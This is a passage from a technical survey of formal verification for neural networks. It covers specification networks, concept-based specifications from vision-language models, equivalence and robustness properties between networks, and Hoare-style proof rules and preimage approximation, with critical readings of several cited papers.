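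Xie and colleagues describe P2 as the requirement that f "classifies the input correctly with high confidence", but the formula does not require the classification to be correct. A network that confidently labels every 3 as an 8 could satisfy it for c = 8. Verifiers can't catch this kind of error because, as *claimcheck* (2026) points out, they have access only to the formal specification, not to the requirement behind it. The *claimcheck* tool has one language model translate a specification into plain English without access to the requirement, then has a second model compare the translation with the requirement. This could expose the omission in P2. It could not establish whether a detector recognises stop signs, because that depends on g's weights.

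All the networks were small and used ReLU activations. To keep the problems tractable, Xie and colleagues shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels and, for P2, the digits to 14 × 14. In the table, "3 × 10" means three hidden layers of ten neurons each.

| Property | Images | Inputs | Hidden layers of f | Hidden layers of g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | MNIST | 784 | 3 × 10 | 3 × 10 | one timeout, otherwise counterexamples |
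| P2 | MNIST | 196 | 1 × 10 | 1 × 10 | counterexamples |
| P3 | MNIST | 784 | 3 × 20 | 3 × 20 | counterexamples |
| P1 | GTSRB | 256 | 3 × 12 | 3 × 5 | proved |
| P2 | GTSRB | 256 | 1 × 10 | 1 × 10 | counterexamples |
| P3 | GTSRB | 256 | 3 × 35 | 3 × 35 | counterexamples |

Xie and colleagues used NSV, their prototype built on Marabou, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per task on a laptop processor. They wanted to show that the approach can run on existing tools, and they say they were not testing how well it scales to huge networks. Cordeiro and colleagues list NESAL as a language with no implementation, which overlooks NSV.

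They count 2,200 tasks, from five repetitions on each of two datasets, with 10 tasks for P1, 200 for P2 and 10 for P3 in each repetition. By this count, NSV proved the property in 50 tasks, all for P1 on traffic signs. They attribute the many counterexamples to not having trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties.

The number 2,200 overstates the size of the experiment, because many of the tasks are related. The 200 tasks for P2 combine ten values of ε, from 0.05 to 0.14, with twenty values of δ, from 1 to 20. If the autoencoder reconstructs an input to within 0.05 and f's confidence is at most 1, the input breaks P2 at ε = 0.05 and δ = 1. It also breaks P2 at every larger ε and δ, so for any one pair of networks, such a counterexample settles all 200 tasks. The ten tasks for P3 are related in the same way, because two networks that differ by more than 0.14 also differ by more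 than 0.05.

P3 had almost no chance of holding in any case, since the outputs of two separately trained networks almost never stay close on unbounded inputs. The experiments also didn't follow the advice to vary the architecture. Both networks had the same hidden layers in every P3 test, as did f and g for P1 on MNIST.

### Were the 50 proofs empty?

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so if a detector g never outputs 1, P1 holds vacuously for every f, including one that classifies at random. Training can easily produce such a detector when the target class is rare. With 43 equally common classes, a network that always outputs 0 is right on about 98 per cent of the images.

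Xie and colleagues believe that f satisfied P1 on the traffic signs because the images are low-resolution. They report no test for vacuous truth, though the sizes of the networks are a reason to suspect it.

The first hidden layer has 12 neurons in f and 5 in g, so f depends on the image only through 12 weighted sums of its pixels, and g only through 5. Suppose that g outputs 1 on some image A, and that f assigns some image B to a class other than c. An image x has the same 5 sums as A and the same 12 sums as B if it satisfies 17 linear equations in 256 unknowns. These have a solution unless some combination of f's sums equals a combination of g's, which would be unlikely for separately trained networks. Given a solution x, g outputs 1 on x, as it does on A, and f assigns x to the same class as B, which is not c, so x is a counterexample to P1.

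Taken literally, P1 can hold only if g never outputs 1 or f outputs c for every image. An f that always outputs c would be useless as a classifier. This is also true for low-resolution images, since 256 pixels are far more than 17.

The argument requires unbounded pixel values, because the solution x may have values outside the normal range. The precondition "true" allows such values, but if the experiments limited them anyway, some or all of the 50 proofs may be genuine. This would be easy to check by running each detector on test images of its own class. If a detector outputs 1 for even one of them, its proof is not vacuous.

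A solver can do a similar check by searching for any input on which g outputs 1, but this is less informative than testing real images because the input it finds may be noise. A detector that responds to some strange pattern but to no actual traffic sign would pass the solver's check.

### Do autoencoders give better counterexamples?

Xie and colleagues removed the autoencoder from P2 to see what it contributed, then checked the remaining property on the MNIST networks with ordinary Marabou. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none that they found looked close to the original digits. With the autoencoder, the counterexamples looked more like handwriting.

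Xie and colleagues show two of these counterexamples and judged the resemblance by eye. Two is a small sample, since they report that NSV ran 1,000 P2 tasks on MNIST and found a counterexample for each. The resemblance is still plausible because the autoencoder has only ten hidden neurons. If its output layer is linear, each output is a weighted sum of ten fixed patterns plus a constant image, and a counterexample has to be within ε of such a sum in every pixel. Patterns learned from digits will look somewhat like digits, and random noise is very unlikely to be close to any combination of them.

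The same limit may exclude most real digits. An image fails the test if the autoencoder gets even one of its 196 pixels wrong by more than ε, and ε was never above 0.14. Ten patterns probably cannot reproduce the edge of every pen stroke that precisely. Xie and colleagues do not report how many real digits passed. If few did, P2 concerned a small set of blurred, digit-like images. That set may still be useful for debugging, but it is a poor substitute for the data.

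### Concepts from vision-language models

In February 2025, 38 researchers met at a Dagstuhl seminar on logic and neural networks. *Logic and Neural Networks*, by Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, reports the seminar's conclusion that verification focuses too heavily on a very specific set of properties. The participants asked for languages that can describe several networks and complex constraints on data.

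Building such a language by training one detector per concept is slow. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) instead take all their concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors, called embeddings, which point in similar directions if the text fits the image. The cosine of the angle between them measures the fit. To define "wheels", Mangal and colleagues average the embeddings of several captions that mention wheels.

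Their language, Con_spec, compares concepts with each other. One of its specifications is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

which means that if the classifier's output is "truck", the image must fit "wheels" better than "ears". It is meant to check that the classifier chose "truck" for the right reason.

Encoding both CLIP and the classifier, a network called ResNet18, would be too much for a solver. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by splitting ResNet18 into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector w of 512 numbers, and a final linear layer that chooses among ten classes. They then train an affine map z = Mw + d that approximates CLIP's embedding of the same image. If q₁ and q₂ are the directions for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1, the comparison becomes

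(z · q₁)/|z| > (z · q₂)/|z|

Cosines are not linear, but the length |z| cancels, and the rest is linear in w. The solver handles only the final layer, the map and a box of allowed values for w, and takes at most a few seconds per specification.

Mangal and colleagues built boxes around the vectors of known images and measured how badly each specification failed inside them. Tighter boxes gave smaller violations. For trucks, two of the eleven tightest boxes satisfied every specification, and for cars one of ten did, but each of these three boxes contained only one valid input. These successes are almost vacuous, since we could have checked each input by running the network once. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and they attribute many of the failures to noise in the boxes. A box around real vectors also contains vectors that no image produces, and they say that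 defining realistic inputs exactly is an unsolved problem.

Their shortcut also removes the independence that Xie and colleagues wanted between the network under test and the specification. The concepts depend on w, which comes from ResNet18's encoder, so if the encoder doesn't capture the wheels, z may lack them too. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly classifies a plane that ResNet18 misclassifies as a ship. When they compute the embedding from ResNet18's vector instead, CLIP's classification also changes to "ship". They check their concepts on labelled images and verify only comparisons that hold for more than 95 per cent of the training images, but both checks are averages over ordinary images.

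Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, go further and use CLIP both as the classifier and as the source of the concepts. They ask how far an image can change in some describable way before its class changes. For a photograph of gyoza (Japanese dumplings), they take the prompts "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the two prompts span a plane, and Yang and colleagues rotate the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane while keeping the rest fixed. The difference between the scores of any two classes is then

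A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where φ is the angle and A, B and C are known numbers. Solving for the angles at which this is zero gives the exact points where the class can change, with no search over branches. On a scale from 0 to 1, their example remains "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa".

The calculation is exact for embeddings, but it is an assumption that the rotation corresponds to a dumpling becoming more triangular. Yang and colleagues allow for an error of up to δ between matching images and texts, and show that the class is safe wherever its lead over every other class is large enough compared with δ. They try a range of values for δ rather than measuring it for real images.

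Yang and colleagues also compared the rotation with sequences of real photographs by measuring the share of each path on which the class stays the same. For aircraft seen from different angles, the two shares differed by 26.8 percentage points on average. For several other changes the difference was zero, but this can also happen when the class changes on neither path. The comparison is also partly circular, because they used the vision-language model itself to order the photographs.

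Other projects use such models to supply the basic facts for a logical formula. In *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (2024), a vision-language model labels statements such as "person in the car" true or false in each frame of a video, and a formula specifies the order in which they should become true. Calibration sets the thresholds for labelling a statement true, so here too the result depends on how accurately the model labels the frames.

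*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) checks a model's reasoning without trying to specify perception. The model writes a medical report with findings and a diagnosis, and the SMT solver Z3 checks whether the diagnosis follows from the findings under rules that clinicians have reviewed. If the model reports a fracture that is not in the image, a diagnosis that follows from the fracture still passes.

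## Relations between networks that people want to prove

A specification network takes effort to train, and someone has to check that it has learned the right concept. Engineers who modify a network they already trust can avoid this work by using the old network as the specification for the new one.

People modify networks for many reasons. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Both reduce the resources needed to run the network. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Retraining and repair change the weights to correct mistakes or to protect the network against adversarial inputs. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) lists distillation and security updates among the uses of equivalence proofs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern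 and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a network that sorts particle jets in real time would have to be very small.

If the engineers kept the old network's test inputs, they can run the new network on them and need no proof for those inputs. A proof of equivalence helps with evidence that they cannot easily reproduce, such as years of use on the road. It also covers untested inputs, where the change might have introduced new errors.

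### Close outputs

Two networks f and g are ε-equivalent on a set X of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in X:

```
{ x₁ = x₂ ∧ x₁ ∈ X }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{ ‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ ε }
```

X is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper bound for each input. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a vector. Eleftheriadis and colleagues consider three norms: the sum of the absolute differences (L1), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest absolute difference in any coordinate (L∞). With ε = 0, the two networks must compute the same function on X, which is too strict a requirement for a network after pruning or rounding.

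Despite its name, ε-equivalence is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. If g is within 0.1 of f and h is within 0.1 of g, then h may be as much as 0.2 away from f. After ten updates, each within 0.1 of the previous version, we know only that the latest version is within 1 of the original. To keep the 0.1 bound, engineers have to compare every new version with the original.

### The same class

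Users of a classifier often care only about the class with the highest score. Top-1 equivalence has the same precondition and the same two calls, but its postcondition is

argmax(y₁) = argmax(y₂)

*CEG4N* (2022) uses this property to compare a network with its quantised version. Top-k equivalence, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues define it, requires both networks to rank the same k classes highest, in the same order. For instance, the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) give the same complete ranking. This stronger property suits a system that shows its user several suggestions. Both properties are transitive, so if one holds between each version of a network and the next, it also holds between the first version and the last.

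When classes tie for the highest score, Eleftheriadis and colleagues choose the one that comes first in the list. Teuber and colleagues formalise Top-1 equivalence as the condition that any class with the highest score in f also has the highest score in g, including ties in both cases. Read literally, this makes a network that returns 0 for every class equivalent to every f, since all its classes tie for first place. We can rule this out by requiring g's highest score to be strictly higher than the others whenever f's is.

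### The margin lemma

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends ε-equivalence for networks that predict numbers and Top-1 equivalence for classifiers. Neither property implies the other, although the paper describes Top-1 equivalence as the more relaxed of the two. If f returns (0.51, 0.49) and g returns (0.49, 0.51), each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks choose different classes. If f returns (10, 0) and g returns (5, 0), they choose the same class, but the first score differs by 5.

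It also matters whether we compare the raw scores or the probabilities that many classifiers compute from them. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which gives class i the probability

e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ)

where z₁, …, zₙ are the raw scores. Softmax turns (10, 0) and (5, 0) into probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.9933 for the first class, which differ by less than 0.007.

A large enough winning margin connects the two properties:

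**Suppose f's highest score on x exceeds each of its other scores by more than 2ε, and each of g's scores on x is within ε of f's. Then f and g choose the same class for x.**

To prove it, let i be the class that f chooses and j any other class. Compared with f, g can lower the score of i by at most ε and raise the score of j by at most ε, so

gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x) ≥ (fᵢ(x) − ε) − (fⱼ(x) + ε) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) − 2ε > 0

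The lemma fails if the margin is exactly 2ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, f can output (0.51, 0.49) while g outputs (0.5, 0.5), which is a tie. The lemma uses the L∞ norm. If ε bounds the L1 distance instead, a margin above ε is enough, because the changes to the two scores cannot add up to more than ε.

One proof of ε-equivalence can therefore show that f and g assign the same class to many inputs. If ε = 0.5, g assigns the same class as f to every image in X that f classifies with a margin above 1.

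### Agreement above a confidence threshold

Top-1 equivalence rarely holds on a large region. Suppose f has the scores (10x, 0) and g has the scores (10x + 0.1, 0), for x between −1 and 1. Their scores never differ by more than 0.1, but f predicts the first class when x > 0 and g predicts it when x > −0.01, so they disagree between −0.01 and 0. Any change that moves a decision boundary inside the region, however slightly, creates a strip where the two networks disagree. As Teuber and colleagues point out, pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere.

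They therefore require agreement only where f is confident. The confidence, conf, is the highest of the softmax probabilities. For a threshold κ of at least 1/2, the postcondition becomes

conf(y₁) ≥ κ → argmax(y₁) = argmax(y₂)

where conf(y₁) is f's confidence. In the example, f's confidence on the strip is below 0.525, so the property holds with κ = 0.53. Teuber and colleagues call it δ-Top-1 equivalence and write δ for the threshold.

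LRA cannot express softmax, but it can express a condition that every confident output satisfies. If class i has probability at least κ, any other class j has probability at most 1 − κ. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^(zᵢ − zⱼ), so

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(κ/(1 − κ))

The linear condition is equivalent to the original condition for two classes, but for more classes it also admits some less confident outputs. With ten classes and κ = 0.9, the largest logit must exceed each of the others by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If it exceeds all nine by exactly that amount, the other classes together receive half of the probability, so the confidence is only 0.5. A proof that uses the linear condition is still valid because it covers every input that meets the original condition. A counterexample may be spurious, so we have to compute its actual confidence.

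This inequality and the margin lemma together imply that if f and g are ε-equivalent, so that g's raw scores are within ε of f's, the networks agree wherever f's confidence exceeds 1/(1 + e^(−2ε)). This threshold is about 0.88 for ε = 1, the value Teuber and colleagues use for networks that recognise digits.

The threshold applies only to f, so if κ = 0.9 and f classifies an image as a cat with confidence 0.6, the property allows g to classify it as a dog with confidence 0.99. Teuber and colleagues accept this because they treat f, including its confidence, as trustworthy. The property is also not transitive, because g may choose the same class as f with low confidence where f is confident. A proof that compares a third network with g at the same threshold would then not cover that input.

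### Relations between two runs of one network

Relations between two runs of one network have the same form, with f in both calls. An example is global robustness, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* defines for a single output over a box Ω of inputs. If two inputs in Ω differ by at most ε in every coordinate, that output must differ by at most δ. For example, a network for adaptive cruise control should not make the car accelerate in one situation and brake hard in an almost identical one.

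Every ReLU network has this property for some δ, because it is continuous and has only finitely many slopes, so the question is how small δ can be. A small δ also limits the output's total range. If every side of the box Ω has length 1 and ε = 0.1, we can get from any input to any other in ten steps of at most 0.1, so the output varies by at most 10δ over Ω.

Monotonicity needs no tolerances. If the predicted price of a house should not fall when the floor area or the number of rooms increases, we can prove the property for each feature separately. Together, the two proofs show that the predicted price does not fall when both features increase, since we can change one feature at a time.

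Fairness, in the version of Xie and colleagues, requires the same output for two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, also allow small differences in the other numerical features. If s is the sensitive feature and n the vector of the others, the triple is

```
{ s₁ ≠ s₂ ∧ ‖n₁ − n₂‖ ≤ ε }
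y₁ ← f(s₁, n₁) ∧ y₂ ← f(s₂, n₂)
{ argmax(y₁) = argmax(y₂) }
```

For several sensitive features, their formula requires all of them to differ at once, so the property does not cover two applicants who differ in sex but not in ethnicity. Checking one feature at a time, as they do in their experiments, is safer.

### Why the predicted class cannot be globally robust

No classifier that uses at least two classes on a box can give the same class to every pair of inputs within ε of each other, however small ε is. This rules out what seems a natural definition of global robustness for such classifiers.

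Suppose f classifies image A as a cat and image B as a dog. If we move from A to B in a straight line, in steps no longer than ε, the class must change during some step. The two ends of that step are a counterexample to the property. The same argument works on any connected domain, since we can get from any point to any other in small steps. The property can hold only if the classes lie in separate parts of the domain with gaps wider than ε between them.

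Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier fairness verifiers that create such gaps by comparing only inputs with the same categorical features, such as the same type of loan. But the walk still rules out any change of class within each part, so changing only the numerical features could never change the decision.

A confidence threshold solves the problem because a classifier with continuous scores cannot be confident at a decision boundary. Two classes tie for first place there, so neither can have a probability above one half. Athavale and colleagues therefore use the postcondition

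conf(y₁) > κ → argmax(y₁) = argmax(y₂)

for both global robustness and fairness. Teuber and colleagues later adapted the idea to pairs of networks. For the scores (10x, 0) and ε = 0.1, two inputs with different classes must lie on opposite sides of 0 and within 0.1 of each other. Each is then less than 0.1 from the boundary and has a confidence below 0.732, so the property holds with κ = 0.74.

The margin lemma's threshold applies to any two score vectors, including two outputs of the same network. If inputs within ε of each other always have scores within δ, the class can change only where the confidence is at most 1/(1 + e^(−2δ)).

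The threshold depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the decision boundary. The scores (100x, 0) give the same classes as (10x, 0), but κ must be about 0.99995. With the scores (x, 0), the confidence never exceeds 0.732 for x between −1 and 1, so the property holds vacuously for κ = 0.75. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass this way. They point to research on calibration, which tries to make a network's confidence match its accuracy.

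### Thresholds found in practice

Athavale and colleagues tested their property on networks of up to 50 neurons trained on four public datasets. One network, trained on the German Credit dataset, classifies applicants as good or bad credit risks. They found counterexamples to its global robustness for thresholds below 0.7 and proved it robust "for all input distances" for thresholds above 0.75.

Taken literally, this result is vacuous. If robustness holds at every distance, all applicants must be in the same class as any applicant classified with confidence above 0.75. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network assigns both classes, so no applicant can have a confidence above 0.75. The tests covered distances up to 1, which includes every pair of applicants if all features range from 0 to 1. If some features have a wider range, the tests don't cover every pair, and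 the proof may be meaningful. A single applicant with a confidence above 0.75 would show that the result is not vacuous.

The fairness results are easier to interpret. The German Credit network was fair with respect to gender and age at a confidence threshold of 0.5. With two classes, the confidence is never below 0.5, so this result covers every applicant except those for whom the two classes tie exactly.

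The network for COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, did much worse. For gender, they found counterexamples at every confidence threshold they tried. For ethnicity, they could prove fairness only above 0.999, which took nearly three hours. One counterexample showed that a defendant's class could change with ethnicity at a true confidence of 0.969. Between 0.969 and 0.999 they could not decide whether the network was fair, because it has three outputs and their approximation of softmax is inexact for more than two. The error grows with the number of outputs, which limited their method to networks with two to five outputs.

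### Choosing a norm and a region

A value of ε means little without the norm. If two networks differ by 0.1 in each of ten outputs, the distance between their outputs is 0.1 in L∞, about 0.32 in L2 and 1 in L1. L∞ suits outputs that people read separately, such as the scores for different manoeuvres. L1 is better when the total error matters.

The choice of region X often matters more. In *NEURODIFF*, Paulsen and Wang (2020) give the example of a small network whose weights they round to whole numbers. They ask how far this can move its output when the two inputs lie in a fixed box, each between −2 and 2. For the particle data, Teuber and colleagues use boxes that extend between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations in each feature. For digits, they use small regions around 100 reference images, although they cite criticism that such regions are not necessarily meaningful specifications. A larger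 box covers more real inputs, but the triple is false if the networks disagree on even one unrealistic input in the box.

After a repair, X should leave out the inputs whose outputs the engineers meant to change. Otherwise a successful repair would violate the specification.

### What a small worst-case distance guarantees

Some properties of f carry over to g with a slightly weaker bound. The ACAS Xu property from Albarghouthi requires a score to stay below 1,500. If f's score stays below 1,400 and g is within 100 of f on the same inputs, g satisfies the property. Monotonicity carries over less well. If f never predicts a lower price for a larger house and g is within 1,000 of f, g may predict a price up to 2,000 lower for the larger house, because it can be 1,000 above f for the smaller house and 1,000 below f for the larger one.

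A network that is ε-equivalent to a bad predictor is also a bad predictor, to within ε. A large worst-case distance may come from a single strange input, so it does not imply that the networks usually differ. Expressing "usually" requires averages, which these triples do not contain.

Two controllers whose outputs are close on every input may still behave differently over time. Suppose f and g control the speed of two identical cars in the same traffic. Their first commands differ slightly, so a moment later the cars are at slightly different distances from the vehicle ahead. The networks then receive different inputs, x and x′, but ε-equivalence compares their outputs only on the same input.

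Global robustness can fill this gap. If x and x′ are close enough for f's outputs on them to differ by at most δ, then

|f(x) − g(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − g(x′)| ≤ δ + ε

This bounds the difference between the commands at a single moment. The cars may still drift further apart with each command, and the bound no longer applies once their inputs differ by more than the robustness property allows.

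## Proof rules for a single network and for a pair

The methods so far translate a whole triple into one formula and pass it to a solver. Hoare's method instead applies a rule to each statement of a program and combines the results. For ReLU networks we need only his rules for assignment, if-then-else and sequence, together with the rule of consequence, which lets us strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition. These rules remain valid for networks, but their usefulness depends on how large the intermediate conditions grow and how much precision we lose by keeping them small.

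### Working backwards through the layers

Hoare's assignment axiom turns a postcondition into a precondition by substitution. The result is the weakest precondition, which is true of exactly those inputs from which the program ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition. A triple {P} C {Q} therefore holds if and only if P implies the weakest precondition of Q.

An affine layer z = Wx + b is an assignment, so we get its weakest precondition by replacing z with Wx + b in the postcondition Q. If Q consists of linear inequalities, the precondition consists of the same number of linear inequalities.

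A ReLU is less convenient. The weakest precondition of v := ReLU(z) is

(z > 0 ∧ Q[v := z]) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ Q[v := 0])

which contains two copies of Q. The next ReLU doubles the formula again, so a network with n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ copies.

Take the function f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) from the earlier worked example, and ask which inputs give f(x) ≤ 0.5. In terms of the two ReLU outputs, the postcondition is p₁ − p₂ ≤ 0.5. Going back through the ReLUs, whose inputs are a₁ and a₂, gives four cases:

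- a₁ > 0 and a₂ > 0, with a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.5
- a₁ > 0 and a₂ ≤ 0, with a₁ ≤ 0.5
- a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ > 0, with −a₂ ≤ 0.5
- a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0, with 0 ≤ 0.5

We substitute 2x for a₁ and x for a₂. The two middle cases become impossible, because 2x and x have the same sign. The first case becomes 0 < x ≤ 0.5 and the last becomes x ≤ 0, so the weakest precondition is x ≤ 0.5.

We carried the two impossible cases back to the input before we could discard them. In a deep network, most of the 2ⁿ cases may be impossible. Verifiers usually split one ReLU at a time instead and recompute the bounds on the other neurons after each split, which limits the exponential growth of the search tree, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains.

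### Approximate preconditions

The weakest precondition, viewed as a set of inputs, is the preimage of the allowed outputs. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, according to Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, which means it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. A solver can refute a triple by finding one input that meets the precondition but produces a disallowed output, whereas computing the preimage requires accounting for every input.

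Researchers therefore approximate the weakest precondition. An under-approximation contains only inputs for which Q holds, so it is a sufficient precondition and gives a true triple. An over-approximation contains every such input and perhaps others, so it is a necessary condition, and Q fails for any input outside it.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, compute both kinds with a tool called PREMAP2. The tool encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

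αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. Combining these bounds through the layers gives linear bounds on the output.

We can do this by hand for f with x between −1 and 1. The upper line gives ReLU(2x) ≤ x + 1, and the lower line with α = 0 gives ReLU(x) ≥ 0. So f(x) ≤ x + 1, and x ≤ −0.5 is a sufficient precondition for f(x) ≤ 0.5. For a necessary condition, we use ReLU(2x) ≥ 2x and ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, which give f(x) ≥ 1.5x − 0.5. Any input with f(x) ≤ 0.5 must then satisfy x ≤ 2/3. The exact boundary is x = 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 2/3.

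PREMAP2 narrows this gap by splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input. Splitting on the sign of x makes the second ReLU exact in each half. The tool also carries the split back to the input, where it tightens the range of x, and then forward again. This makes the first ReLU exact too. Together, the two halves give x ≤ 0.5.

Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on traffic signs with a small patch, between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels, that an attacker may fill with any colours. The target was to cover 90 per cent of the preimage within ten minutes. For a convolutional network, PREMAP2 met this target in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for its predecessor, PREMAP. On one of five small control tasks, it covered only 47 per cent before time ran out. These coverage figures are estimates from random samples, but the triples do not depend on them, because every input in the under-approximation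 satisfies Q.

Some classifiers have an extra output for unfamiliar inputs. An earlier tool, which computed only an over-approximation, could certify that such a network treats certain inputs as outliers. PREMAP2 also computes an under-approximation, so it can also certify that the network treats other inputs as familiar.

The size of a preimage also gives the proportion of inputs that lead to a given output, which a Hoare triple cannot express. Björklund and colleagues calculate that a small network predicts a high income for between 51.1 and 53.2 per cent of women and between 66.9 and 68.5 per cent of men, with these bounds averaged over repeated runs. They conclude that the network always violates their fairness threshold of 0.15. If the threshold refers to the difference between the two groups, however, the average bounds do not establish this, because they guarantee a gap of only 13.7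 percentage points.

Marzari and colleagues give up certainty in return for speed. Their method, RF-ProVe, samples inputs, labels them by running the network, and trains decision trees that divide the input space into boxes. It then tests each promising box with n new random points, where

n = ln δ / ln R

and keeps the box if all of them satisfy Q. If less than a fraction R of the box satisfied Q, the chance that all n points pass would be below Rⁿ = δ. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 this takes 459 points. Such a box is not a precondition in Hoare's sense, since up to 1 per cent of it may violate Q, and an attacker would look for exactly that part. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without new points if it already contains n positive training points. The formula gives less assurance there, because the tree drew the box around those points after seeing their labels.

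Other work makes the preimage easier to compute by changing the network. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proposes TRIO, a network design for which preimages are always finite unions of ellipsoidal regions. TRIO networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. For functions of limited steepness, the proven error bound shrinks in proportion to Q^(−1/d), where Q is here the number of components and d the number of inputs. Halving the bound therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many components, or 1,024 times as many for ten inputs. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) keeps an ordinary network and uses approximate preimages during training to find whole regions, rather than single counterexamples, where a safety certificate fails.

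### DeepInfer's preconditions

Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, also work backwards through a network, using rules they present as a weakest precondition calculus. Their tool, DeepInfer, starts from a condition on the output, such as a score of at least 0.95, and derives one bound for each input feature. It then uses violations of these bounds in new data as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

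DeepInfer's rules multiply the bound on a layer's output by a least-squares inverse of the weights. They do not compute weakest preconditions in Dijkstra's or Hoare's sense. For a layer y = x₁ − x₂ and the postcondition y ≥ 1, the weakest precondition is x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, which constrains the two features jointly. The rules give x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ −0.5. This condition is not sufficient, because the input (0.5, 3) meets it but has output −2.5. It is not necessary either, because the input (2, −1) violates the bound on x₂ but has output 3.

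As printed, the rule for a linear layer also wrongly subtracts the bias after multiplying by the inverse, instead of before. For y = 2x + 4 and y ≥ 10, it gives x ≥ 10/2 − 4 = 1, but the correct answer is x ≥ 3.

In practice DeepInfer is a statistical test. It counts how often validation data violates each feature's bound, takes the average count as a threshold, and passes the counts for new data through a small decision tree that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 models for tabular data, such as medical records and credit applications. DeepInfer reached a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for an earlier tool, SelfChecker.

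Their definitions suggest that recall is the share of correct predictions that the tool trusts, and that F1 combines this with the share of trusted predictions that are correct. If so, trusting every prediction also scores well. For a model with 77 per cent accuracy, like the diabetes model in their introductory example, it gives a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.87. The tool compares favourably with SelfChecker, but recall and F1 alone do not show that the preconditions separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

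### A bound after every layer

Hoare's sequence rule lets us prove a program in stages. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, then so does {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. We can write the conditions between the statements, which gives a proof outline:

```
{ −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 }
a₁ := 2x; a₂ := x
{ −2 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2 ∧ −1 ≤ a₂ ≤ 1 }
p₁ := ReLU(a₁); p₂ := ReLU(a₂)
{ 0 ≤ p₁ ≤ 2 ∧ 0 ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 }
y := p₁ − p₂
{ −1 ≤ y ≤ 2 }
```

Each step is correct, and no step could have tighter bounds given the line before it. Yet f's outputs on this interval range only from 0 to 1. The outline doesn't record that p₁ is always twice p₂, so it allows p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 0 together. If we add the equation p₁ = 2p₂ to the third condition, then y = p₂ and the outline proves 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.

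The loss comes from our choice of intermediate conditions, not from the rules themselves. Somebody had to invent the loop invariant for the division program, but abstract interpretation chooses a network's intermediate conditions automatically. It fixes a family of conditions in advance, such as one interval per neuron, and computes a member of that family after every layer. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) explains that interval analysis is one instance of this framework. Richer families keep linear expressions in the inputs, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons' values but takes more computation.

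### Logics for two programs

For a pair of networks, we could write two such outlines and compare their final lines. Logicians who reason about pairs of ordinary programs have found that it often helps to compare the outlines earlier.

Benton (2004), in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, treats program properties as relations between states and gives a relational version of Hoare logic. His main concern is the transformations that compilers make to speed up programs, such as removing code that has no effect. The usual notation for a judgement is

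c₁ ~ c₂ : P ⇒ Q

In a Boston University course on the logic, this judgement means that if P holds between the two starting states, then either both programs terminate and Q holds between their final states, or neither terminates. Networks always terminate, so for them the judgement is a relational triple with two calls.

The assignment rule substitutes on both sides at once. Suppose a compiler replaces y := x + x with y := 2·x. We can prove that both versions end with the same y without knowing its value. Substituting in y₁ = y₂ gives x₁ + x₁ = 2·x₂, which follows from x₁ = x₂.

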